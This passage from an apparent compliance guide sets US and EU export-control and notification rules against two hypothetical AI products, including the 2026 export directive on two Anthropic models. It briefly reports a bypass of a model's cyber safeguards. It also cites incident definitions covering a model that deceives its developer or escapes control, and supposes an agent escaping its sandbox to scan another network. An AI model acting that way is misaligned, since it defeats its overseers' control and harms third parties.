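The second is Licence Exception ACE, for authorised cybersecurity exports. It permits many exports of 4D004 items without an individual licence, but not to embargoed countries. It also restricts exports to many government buyers, and to private buyers in countries such as China and Russia. An exporter cannot use ACE if it knows or has reason to know that someone will use the item to compromise a computer system without permission from the system's owner, operator or administrator. The ownership check that A's maker needs as a safeguard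 is therefore also evidence for its export file.

A product may meet both the encryption and the intrusion-software definitions. BIS generally classifies such a product under the encryption entry as long as the controlled encryption function remains usable. A version of A that customers install might therefore fall under 5D002, and the license exception to examine would be ENC rather than ACE.

### EAR99 and the checks on each sale

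An item that is subject to the EAR but matches no entry on the control list is classified as EAR99. Most EAR99 exports need no licence, but embargoes and restrictions on particular customers and uses still apply.

For a listed item, the exporter compares the reasons for control in the item's entry with a country chart to see whether the destination requires a licence, then checks for an exception. It must also screen the customer against government lists, such as the Entity List of organisations to which exports of specified items require a licence. It needs to ask about the end use too, because Part 744 of the EAR restricts exports connected with weapons of mass destruction and with military-intelligence users in certain countries, even if the item is ordinary. An exporter who ignores warning signs can't rely on ignorance, because the EAR definition of knowledge includes awareness of a high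 probability that a circumstance exists or will occur.

A company can also export without sending anything abroad, by releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the US. BIS calls this a "deemed export" and treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. US permanent residents and people with certain protected status do not count as foreign persons. The rule does not cover object code (the compiled form that a computer runs), so letting an engineer run a program is treated differently from letting them read its source code. For an AI company, this means checking who can open the weights, training code and exploit tools, as well as who buys the product.

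US sanctions are separate from the EAR and can restrict services too, so selling API access may break sanctions law even if it involves no export under the EAR.

### Signatures, rulings and records

The EAR do not specify who must sign a classification. In most companies, a trade compliance manager or export lawyer signs it after an engineer confirms the technical facts. The signature covers the classification code and the licence analysis. Whoever approves the launch is responsible for accepting the remaining misuse risk. If a company the size of A's maker has no export specialist, it should pay outside counsel to review the first classification. The head of sales should not sign alone, since that person could lose a customer if a licence is required.

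The company can ask BIS for an official classification, which identifies the product's code, or an advisory opinion on whether a planned transaction needs a licence or how a rule applies to it. The EAR set nominal deadlines of 14 days for an ordinary classification and 30 days for an opinion, but a company should allow longer. A request is worthwhile if two reasonable readings would lead to different licence requirements, and it is mandatory for some encryption products. The answer is only as reliable as the description BIS receives, so an answer to a request that called A a "code quality assistant" would provide little protection.

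A useful record contains:

- the product version and each separate item in it, with the technical facts that affect the code
- the entries that the reviewer considered, including those rejected, with reasons
- the destination, customer checks, stated end use, and any licence or exception relied on
- the names of the engineer and the export reviewer, the date, and any correspondence with BIS
- the changes that would require a new classification

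The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) generally require exporters to keep export records for five years. Recording the reasons for rejecting a control list entry helps a later reviewer decide whether a new exploit feature has changed the product's classification.

### Classifying Products A and B

Suppose model B's weights stay on its maker's machines in the US, and customers install a small program to reach the API. Product A comes as a hosted service and as a program that runs inside the customer's network. Both versions of A call the fine-tuned copy of B, which also runs on the machines of B's maker.

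| Step | Product B | Product A |
|---|---|---|
| Subject to the EAR? | Yes; the weights are unpublished | Yes; the software is unpublished |
| Encryption | Customer program probably 5D992 | Installed version probably 5D002; its attack functions may require a request to BIS |
| Intrusion software | Probably outside 4D004, because B is a general model | Probably meets 4D004, because its maker modified it to generate exploits |
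| Working classification | Weights EAR99; customer program 5D992 | 5D002 if the encryption entry takes priority, otherwise 4D004 |
| Sale to a private company in the EU | API access is not an export under BIS's older advice | Installed version usually needs no individual licence if the conditions of ENC or ACE are met |
| Checks that matter most | Foreign staff with access to the weights; restricted customers | Right to test the code; government customers; foreign engineers with access to exploit source code |

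B's classification is fairly easy to defend, with one uncertainty. BIS's older advice concerns the use of software over a network, and it doesn't clearly settle how the rules apply when a model's answer to a foreign user contains controlled technology, such as detailed instructions for developing a listed item. B's maker should address this in its file and not assume that offering the model through an API resolves it.

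A's maker should ask BIS to classify the installed version before launch. The hosted version looks simpler because customers receive results but not the software. A one-line classification would still be risky, because the maker could later move part of the agent onto customers' machines without thinking of that as an export decision.

### The EU equivalent

The EU's dual-use rules are in Regulation 2021/821. The list in Annex I uses much of the same numbering as the US list, because both draw on the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries on export controls. A would again need checking against 4D004 and 5D002. Annex I has no entry written for model weights, so B's weights would probably be unlisted. Each member state's national authority issues its own licences.

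The regulation governs exports from the EU. If the US maker sells A to a French company, US law covers the export. EU law becomes relevant if the French company sends the software to a subsidiary in India, or makes it available electronically to people there. Most transfers between EU countries need no licence.

Article 5 adds a catch-all for unlisted cyber-surveillance items. These are dual-use items specially designed to enable covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. An exporter needs a licence if the authority informs it that such an item is or may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If the exporter finds through its own checks that an item is intended for such a use, it must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require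 a licence.

A tool that examines code for flaws does not watch people, so Article 5 probably does not cover it as sold. That could change if its maker added a module for collecting data from phones and offered the product to a police force. A good EU file would therefore describe the customer and the intended use even when Annex I has no matching entry. The exporter must keep its records for at least five years from the end of the year of export.

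### ECCN 4E091, January 2025 to November 2026

The US list contained an entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091, for 22 months. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added it in January 2025, in a rule that also expanded controls on AI chips. The entry covered unpublished weights from models trained with 10^26 operations or more. BIS imposed a worldwide licence requirement on these weights, with exceptions for companies based in the US and some allied countries. B, at 3×10^26 FLOP, would have been over the threshold.

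BIS also tried to cover less obvious transfers of weights across borders. According to Faegre Drinker, it created a rule for certain weights produced abroad using US technology. It also advised US cloud companies that training an advanced model for a foreign company's US subsidiary and handing over the weights is a warning sign.

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had 120 days from publication to comply (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, 2025). On 13 May, two days before the requirements were due to apply, BIS announced that its officials were not to enforce them, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

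BIS kept entry 4E091 in the regulations for a year and a half after the government announced that nobody would enforce it. A careful company would have recorded both the entry and the announcement. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the rule that formally removed 4E091 and the related provision on foreign-made weights, effective 19 November 2026.

This control never covered open weights. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, gives the practical reason that nobody can contain their distribution once they are published. The entry would therefore have restricted a developer that sent its weights to one foreign data centre, but not one that posted comparable weights for everyone.

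### Controls that remain on weights and remote access

Unpublished weights in the US remain subject to the EAR after the removal of 4E091. They are usually classified as EAR99 unless another entry describes them. An exporter may still need a licence because of the recipient or end use. BIS can also require a licence for a named export by sending the company an is-informed letter.

Remote access is harder to classify. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that using cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found that companies had widely relied on these opinions, which were still on BIS's website after the Anthropic directive.

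The November 2026 rule adds a restriction on remote access to chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the agency wants to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing chip restrictions. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries, or to companies with a parent there. The threshold is 12 million units of BIS's performance measure, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

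This affects model developers indirectly. Holland & Knight report that BIS extends the requirement to data centres whose customers train models for such companies or provide models to them. B's maker, whose machines are in the US, has little to do under this provision. If it moved B to rented machines in Singapore and sold access to Chinese companies, the chip supplier and the data centre could both need information about B's customers.

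The new rule may also exceed BIS's legal powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, and had supported a bill to expand its authority, the Remote Access Security Act. Congress had not passed the bill. WilmerHale also notes that the rule gives BIS a new power to tell individual companies that they need licences for specified items.

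None of these provisions creates a general licence requirement for API access to models, although the Commerce Department had imposed one on two Anthropic models in June.

### The directive on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

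Soon afterwards, the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter requiring a licence to export, re-export or transfer either model, including to any foreign person in the US. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and gave no details of the security concern.

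The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore shut down both models for everyone, though the order did not require it to cut off Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic argued that the reported bypass was narrow and gave attackers no special advantage. In its later tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. If those tests are right, the bypass helped attackers very little, and the shutdown was a false alarm on this concern. However, Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government has not published the evidence outsiders would need to check it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic's position in a letter published on 14 June, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026),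 a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for trusted partners listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Reddie quotes the exemption as expressly including "deemed exports and reexports". The letter did not release Fable 5.

The controls on both models ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which the company said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models and safeguards, faster reports on serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Mythos 5 was still available only to selected organisations.

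### Two legal grounds and the case against them

Mayer Brown identify two powers that the 12 June letter relied on. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS inform a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern.

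Section 744.22(b) applies to any item subject to the EAR, so Fable 5 did not need to be on the control list. The model's hacking abilities also make it plausible that foreign intelligence services would be interested in it. Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic* quotes legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who called the government's legal position "facially plausible" and said export controls can in effect create a licensing regime.

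The main objection is that, under BIS's earlier opinions, Anthropic was not exporting the model. If BIS could already control remote access, it is hard to see why the agency needed the Remote Access Security Act. The government could answer that those opinions covered ordinary cloud software, and that a model that does an attacker's technical work is different. That may be a good reason to change the rule, but it does not show that the existing rule already covered remote access to such a model.

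Mayer Brown raises two further problems. The EAR treat information as technology if it is necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter didn't identify any such item. The military-intelligence provision concerns particular countries, while the letter covered every foreign person. The worldwide scope makes practical sense if officials feared that restricted users would open accounts elsewhere, but it included people who seem very unlikely to be military-intelligence end users, such as a Canadian engineer at a US bank.

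Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House also questioned the process. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026), they asked whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice steps in the 2018 Act, whether rival models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. S&P Global (2026) later reported testimony from BIS head Jeffrey Kessler that no interagency review took place and that an is-informed letter did not require one. That may be correct for a letter under section 744.22(b), but it less clearly answers the members' question about the emerging-technology power.

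A court could have resolved some of this. Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to vacate the order. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the government had exceeded its statutory powers.

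*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, confirms that Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. The court did not rule on whether API access can be an export. The older opinions still support the ordinary reading, but a company cannot assume that BIS will apply them to a model it considers dangerous.

### Differing accounts of the motive

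The official reason was the risk of diversion to military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Reuters, which saw the 12 June letter. Kessler told Congress that the decision followed an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the Commerce Department's technical assessments came from CAISI, its centre for testing frontier models.

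The phone call came from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Fortune (2026) reported that he told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the bypass, but also said he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models. Such a broad concern would seem to call for a common standard, which makes it harder to explain why the order covered only Anthropic.

*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), a Semafor report from June, gave another reason. A person familiar with the matter said officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Semafor could not establish which group it was, how it got access or how the White House found out. Anthropic said officials had not mentioned Chinese access in their discussions about the bypass and the controls. The suspicion would fit the legal ground in the letter, but one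 unnamed source is weak support for it.

Other accounts focus on how Anthropic responded. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the bypass and that the administration acted reluctantly. A senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) also blamed the company's reaction. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) instead emphasised personality clashes and reported Anthropic's claim that the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's deployment.

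Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Sacks denied any connection, and no public evidence proves one, but the earlier dispute gives outsiders a reason to want more than the government's word.

The bypass almost certainly explains the timing, since nearly every account includes it and Anthropic's negotiations produced a safeguard aimed at it. The public evidence does not show how much the suspected Chinese access, the poor relationship or the government's own tests contributed. Each of these causes would call for a different precaution from other developers. A company can repair a safeguard or screen its customers better, but it can do little about a political dispute through its export file.

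### What a correct classification could have predicted

If Anthropic's export reviewers had worked through every step above on 8 June, they would have found unpublished weights subject to the EAR, a 4E091 entry that BIS did not enforce, and advice that remote access was not an export. They would reasonably have concluded that ordinary API access needed no export licence, even though the government required a licence four days later.

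A thorough review could still have identified the general risk of export restrictions. BIS can restrict an item that matches no entry on the Commerce Control List, and the EAR already treat some releases to foreign staff as exports. Anthropic had described Mythos-level cyber abilities as dangerous in the wrong hands. The reviewers could also have asked what would happen if the government ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals overnight. They would have discovered that the company could not separate these users from the rest, so it would have to break the order or close the service.

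Reviewers could not have predicted the date of the restriction, its worldwide scope or the decision to treat API access as a controlled release. Recent policy did not suggest these either. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) notes that the White House had just issued an executive order explicitly barring mandatory government licensing. Reviewers also could not have learned from the classification what Anthropic would need to do to end the restriction, since the government had published no criteria.

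Developers now have more warning that BIS may restrict their models. Kessler told Congress that companies know BIS has tools to limit the spread of models if they do not use the voluntary route in the June order. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish technical limits through 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list, so that developers could classify a model against a known standard before launch.

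Until that happens, an export file for a powerful model should include both a classification code and a plan for a sudden restriction. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to assess users' nationality. Collecting this information from every user would be intrusive and expensive, and probably excessive for most products. B's maker could start by collecting it from business customers and its own staff, and could decide in advance who may suspend access and who will contact BIS.

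A's maker could lose its service in two ways. Mayer Brown mentions cloud tools that find software vulnerabilities as products that could face the same treatment, so BIS might send A's maker its own letter. B's maker might also receive a letter and switch off the model A runs on, as happened to Legion. A's maker should test A on a second model before launch and keep a separate capability rating and export classification for that version, so that it does not have to do this work during a shutdown.

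## When a developer must or may notify a government

A company can classify its product correctly for export without any government learning that a launch is coming. Other laws and agreements determine whether it has to tell a government about the launch or report something that goes wrong afterwards. They rely on notification thresholds, which are levels of compute, revenue, capability or harm above which a government requires or asks a developer to notify it.

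Three US states have passed laws on the most advanced models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* share most of their definitions. A frontier developer is a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Illinois' SB 315 largely follows the other two laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

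| Stage and rule | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Content | Maximum penalty | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch: EU AI Act notice | More than 10^25 FLOP in training | European Commission | Two weeks after the model meets the threshold, or the developer knows it will | Evidence about the threshold; any argument that the model poses no systemic risk | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |
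| Before launch: EU Code of Practice model report | Signatory releases a model with systemic risk | The Commission's AI Office | By release; up to 15 business days later if an interim report arrives on time | Model description, risk assessment, safeguards, reasons for accepting the risk | No separate fine | Only on companies that sign |
| Before launch: California transparency report | Frontier developer | The public | At or before release | Uses and restrictions; large developers add risk assessments | $1 million per violation, large developers only | Yes |
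| Before launch: New York transparency report | Frontier developer | The public | At or before release | As in California | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one, large developers only | Yes, from 1 January 2027 |
| Before launch: New York disclosure statement | Large frontier developer | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Before developing, deploying or operating a model in the state; renewed every two years | Names, addresses, owners, contacts | $1,000 a day, plus unpaid fees | Yes, from 1 January 2027 |
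| Before launch: Illinois transparency report and registration | Frontier developer | The public; state regulators | Report before release | Similar to California; large developers add risk summaries | Check the Act's enforcement provisions | Yes |
| Before launch: Executive Order 14409 | Cyber ability above a classified threshold | US federal agencies | Access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | The model itself | None | No |
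| After an incident: EU AI Act and Code | Serious incident with a systemic-risk model | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | What happened and what the developer did about it | As for the notice | Act yes; exact deadlines only on signatories |
| After an incident: California | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if life is in imminent danger | Date, short description, why it qualifies, any link to internal use | $1 million per violation, large developers only | Yes |
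| After an incident: New York | Critical safety incident | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours to a suitable authority if life is in imminent danger | As in California | As for the transparency report | Yes, from 1 January 2027 |
| After an incident: Illinois | Critical safety incident | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Incident report | Check the Act's enforcement provisions | Yes |

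Developers who also sell in China need to check that country's filing rules for public AI services separately.

### Notice before launch

The EU notice usually comes first. Articles 51 and 52 of the EU AI Act presume that a general-purpose model has the high-impact capabilities that create systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers plan their compute before a large training run, so a company may have to notify the Commission months before it has anything to sell. The company can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or reach are equivalent to those of models above it.

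Signatories of the Code of Practice then send the AI Office a model report by the time they release the model. The report describes the developer's risk assessment and safeguards, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. It is the fullest account of misuse risk that any of these rules requires a developer to give a government at launch. The developer can release the model without waiting for the AI Office's approval.

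California requires no such notice. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website, where state officials can read it at the same time as the public, when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card that contains this information satisfies this requirement.

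Large frontier developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. The state may therefore learn about a model before its release. New York has the same requirement. A company that tests a powerful model internally for six months might report on it twice before launch, but one that goes from training to release in ten weeks might not report on it at all.

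New York comes closest to making a filing a condition of launch. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement and payment of its share of the regulator's costs. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and three contacts, but it doesn't describe what the model can do, so officials can't use it to tell whether a new release is more dangerous than the last. The regulator can add reporting requirements, so developers should check for new ones before each launch.

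In Illinois, frontier developers must publish transparency reports before they deploy new or substantially modified models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Unlike California and New York, the state also requires independent audits of large frontier developers every year from 2028. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report. The developer must also give the full report to the state agency or the Attorney General on request. An annual audit won't catch a bad launch decision in time, but it could reveal that a company has stopped following its own process.

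California and New York also prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The evidence behind a capability rating therefore has legal as well as technical value. If a company publishes a low rating that turns out to be wrong, it will want to show which tests it relied on.

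### Incident reports after launch

California and New York count four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results
- a model deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

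A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute to the incident by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

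The last condition leaves a large gap for dual-use cyber tools. The definition covers expert-level assistance with weapons of mass destruction, but not with hacking. If a criminal group directs B through every step of an attack that causes $2 billion in damage, the incident may fall outside the definition because humans oversaw the attack, even though B helped a lot.

Both laws also exclude risks from information that people can get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion is a legal version of the uplift comparison. A developer therefore can't dismiss dangerous information by showing that a rival's foundation model provides it too.

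The deadlines differ more than the definitions. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York gives them 72 hours, which can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. If B's maker reaches that point at 9 a.m. on a Monday, its New York report is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, even if its engineers need another week to be certain. It can amend the report later. Illinois also allows 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). A company that operates in all three states should plan for the New York deadline.

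The EU's rules cover smaller harms. Under the Code of Practice, signatories make an initial report within two days of learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights. They have ten days for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. If B's maker had signed the Code and someone stole B's weights, it would have to report the theft to the AI Office even if nobody was hurt. In California, the theft alone would not be a critical safety incident.

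Incidents during training and evaluation may also fall below the state thresholds. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that act without instruction and undermine their operators' controls. ExecutiveGov, a news site about the federal government, reports that the practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, and include notifying the government. If A got out of its sandbox during a test and scanned another company's network, A's developer would have good reason to follow this guidance even though no state AI law required a report.

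A government may also hear from a developer's staff. In California, a frontier developer's employees who are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents may report a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, or a violation of the law, to the Attorney General or a federal authority. The developer may not stop them or punish them for doing so. Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who raised the concern. If safety staff disagreed with a rating, officials may receive their account as well as the company's notice.

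State officials normally keep incident reports confidential and publish only anonymous, combined information. California's first yearly report is due from 1 January 2027 and New York's from 1 January 2028. California, New York and Illinois can all accept equivalent federal rules in place of some of their own. In Illinois, federal rules can replace state rules on audits and risk mitigation as well as incident reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

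### Executive Order 14110, revoked in January 2025

The 10^26 figure in the state laws appeared earlier in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than that many operations, including their training plans, how they protected the weights and the results of red-team tests. The threshold was only 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because a much smaller specialised model could be dangerous.

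President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A checklist that still lists this federal reporting duty is out of date.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 on frontier models uses a capability threshold instead of a compute threshold, and it covers only cyber capabilities. The full text is in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and section 3 sets out the review process.

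The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for models' advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold. The NSA director can designate a model that passes the threshold as a covered frontier model after consulting the National Cyber Director, the CISA director and others. The agencies may share their assessments with developers as they see fit, but the order contains no public definition that a company could use to assess its own model.

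The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model still under development meets the designation. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can then choose those partners together, and the partners get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

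The 30 days therefore end when the partners get access, which may be well before the public does. If B's maker planned to give partners access on 1 March 2027, the government's access could start as early as 30 January. An earlier draft had a 90-day period, which Mondaq says was the subject of a compromise between officials focused on national security and those opposed to regulation. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* says an early, unsigned draft would have made the process mandatory.

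Nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. This protection applies only to that section, and it didn't prevent the Commerce Department from using export law to restrict two Anthropic models ten days later.

The order calls for confidentiality, security and intellectual-property protections when a developer provides access, but it creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. A developer that wants to rely on those protections should get them in a signed agreement before providing access.

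Officials made requests before the framework was in place. On 26 June, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 a limited first release, which Sobhan reported was at the government's request. A government can therefore ask a developer to restrict a launch even if the model has not failed any published test. The checklist should name someone who can answer such a request and record the reasons.

### The August framework and CAISI's agreements

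The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. An official confirmed this two days later but gave no details of the framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework is unclassified but not public, and that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft.

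The White House does not seem to have published it since CBS News reported on the delay in September. Most developers therefore have only the June order to work from. They know that a review exists and roughly how long it can last, but not which test scores lead to a designation or what the government expects a participating company to submit.

The framework is separate from the testing agreements between some developers and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, which became CAISSI in autumn 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined them by June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The 2024 agreements gave the government access to major new models before and after release, without a capability threshold. The Congressional Research Service notes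 that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

Under the June order, the NSA designates covered models, and NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role through the Commerce Secretary. The order doesn't mention the existing agreements with CAISI or explain whether a test under one of them would count towards the 30 days. A developer with an agreement should ask both the NSA and CAISI before it fixes a launch date. It should not treat a completed CAISI test as an NSA decision that its model is not covered.

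CAISI may also have limited capacity to help. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent director, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials said the government had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political influence on the centre's findings, while others think closer contact with the president could bring it more money and attention. For a developer, this may mean having no public result to put in its system card.

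The White House Accord is a separate voluntary arrangement. Under it, six companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### Notification for Products A and B

B exceeds every compute and revenue threshold. Its 3×10^26 FLOP is 30 times the EU threshold and three times the threshold in California and New York. Its maker's revenue of $2 billion is four times the two states' $500 million threshold.

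A is a harder case. The training compute for its fine-tuned model, including all of B's, totals 3.003×10^26 FLOP, but A's maker used only 3×10^23 of that. California and New York define a frontier developer by the compute that the person "has used, or intends to use". On the natural reading, A's maker has used 0.3% of the threshold amount and is not a frontier developer.

Both laws count the original training run together with later fine-tuning when they define a frontier model, so someone could argue that A's maker must count B's compute as its own. That reading would turn almost every company that fine-tunes a frontier model into a frontier developer, which fits badly with California's stated aim of avoiding burdens on smaller companies behind the frontier. Even if a court accepted that reading, A's maker would not be a large frontier developer, because its $40 million revenue is 8% of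 the limit.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For B, that threshold is 10^26 FLOP. A's fine-tuning used 0.1% of B's training compute, so its maker would have needed about 333 times as much to reach the threshold.

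If A's maker could not find out or estimate how much compute B used, it would compare its own compute with a third of the systemic-risk threshold, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. A would still be 11 times too small to reach that figure.

| Rule | Product B | Product A |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission; pass the model report to the AI Office if the maker has signed the Code | No notice, because the fine-tuning is far below one third of B's compute |
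| California, New York and Illinois | Comply as a large frontier developer | Probably no duties |
| Executive Order 14409 | May ask for a designation; the High cyber rating is a reason to do so | May also ask; the demonstrated High rating is a stronger reason |
| Incident reports | Report incidents that involve B, including its use inside A | Tell B's maker quickly; check ordinary security laws |

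Under both state laws, making a frontier model available for others to modify or combine with software counts as deployment. B's maker must also report incidents related to its frontier models. An incident caused by A could therefore start the reporting period for B's maker, although A's maker is most likely to notice it. Their contract should require A's maker to report a suspected incident to B's maker within hours and name the person who receives the report at night and on weekends.

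A's maker may still have duties under laws that were not written for AI. Since September 2026, for example, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software products sold in the EU to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in those products, with an early warning due within 24 hours. This requirement could apply to the version of A that customers install.

B's maker could also face a much larger fine under the EU AI Act, up to 3% of its revenue, or $60 million, than under California law. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.05% of the company's revenue, less than it might earn by launching a day earlier. That fine gives the company little financial reason to comply, so California has to rely more on publicity and employees' reports.

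### What each kind of trigger misses

Compute is the easiest trigger to apply early. A developer can calculate it before training starts, and can't lower it by choosing a convenient test. It also does well on two criteria that California's Department of Technology must consider when it recommends annual updates to the law's definitions: whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify this.

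In the invented tests, A turned more flaws into working exploits than B did, but the threshold requires only B's maker to notify anyone. Smaller general models also improve over time, so a fixed threshold can miss a new model that is as capable as an older one above it. A large model would trigger the duties even if its cyber and biology skills were weak.

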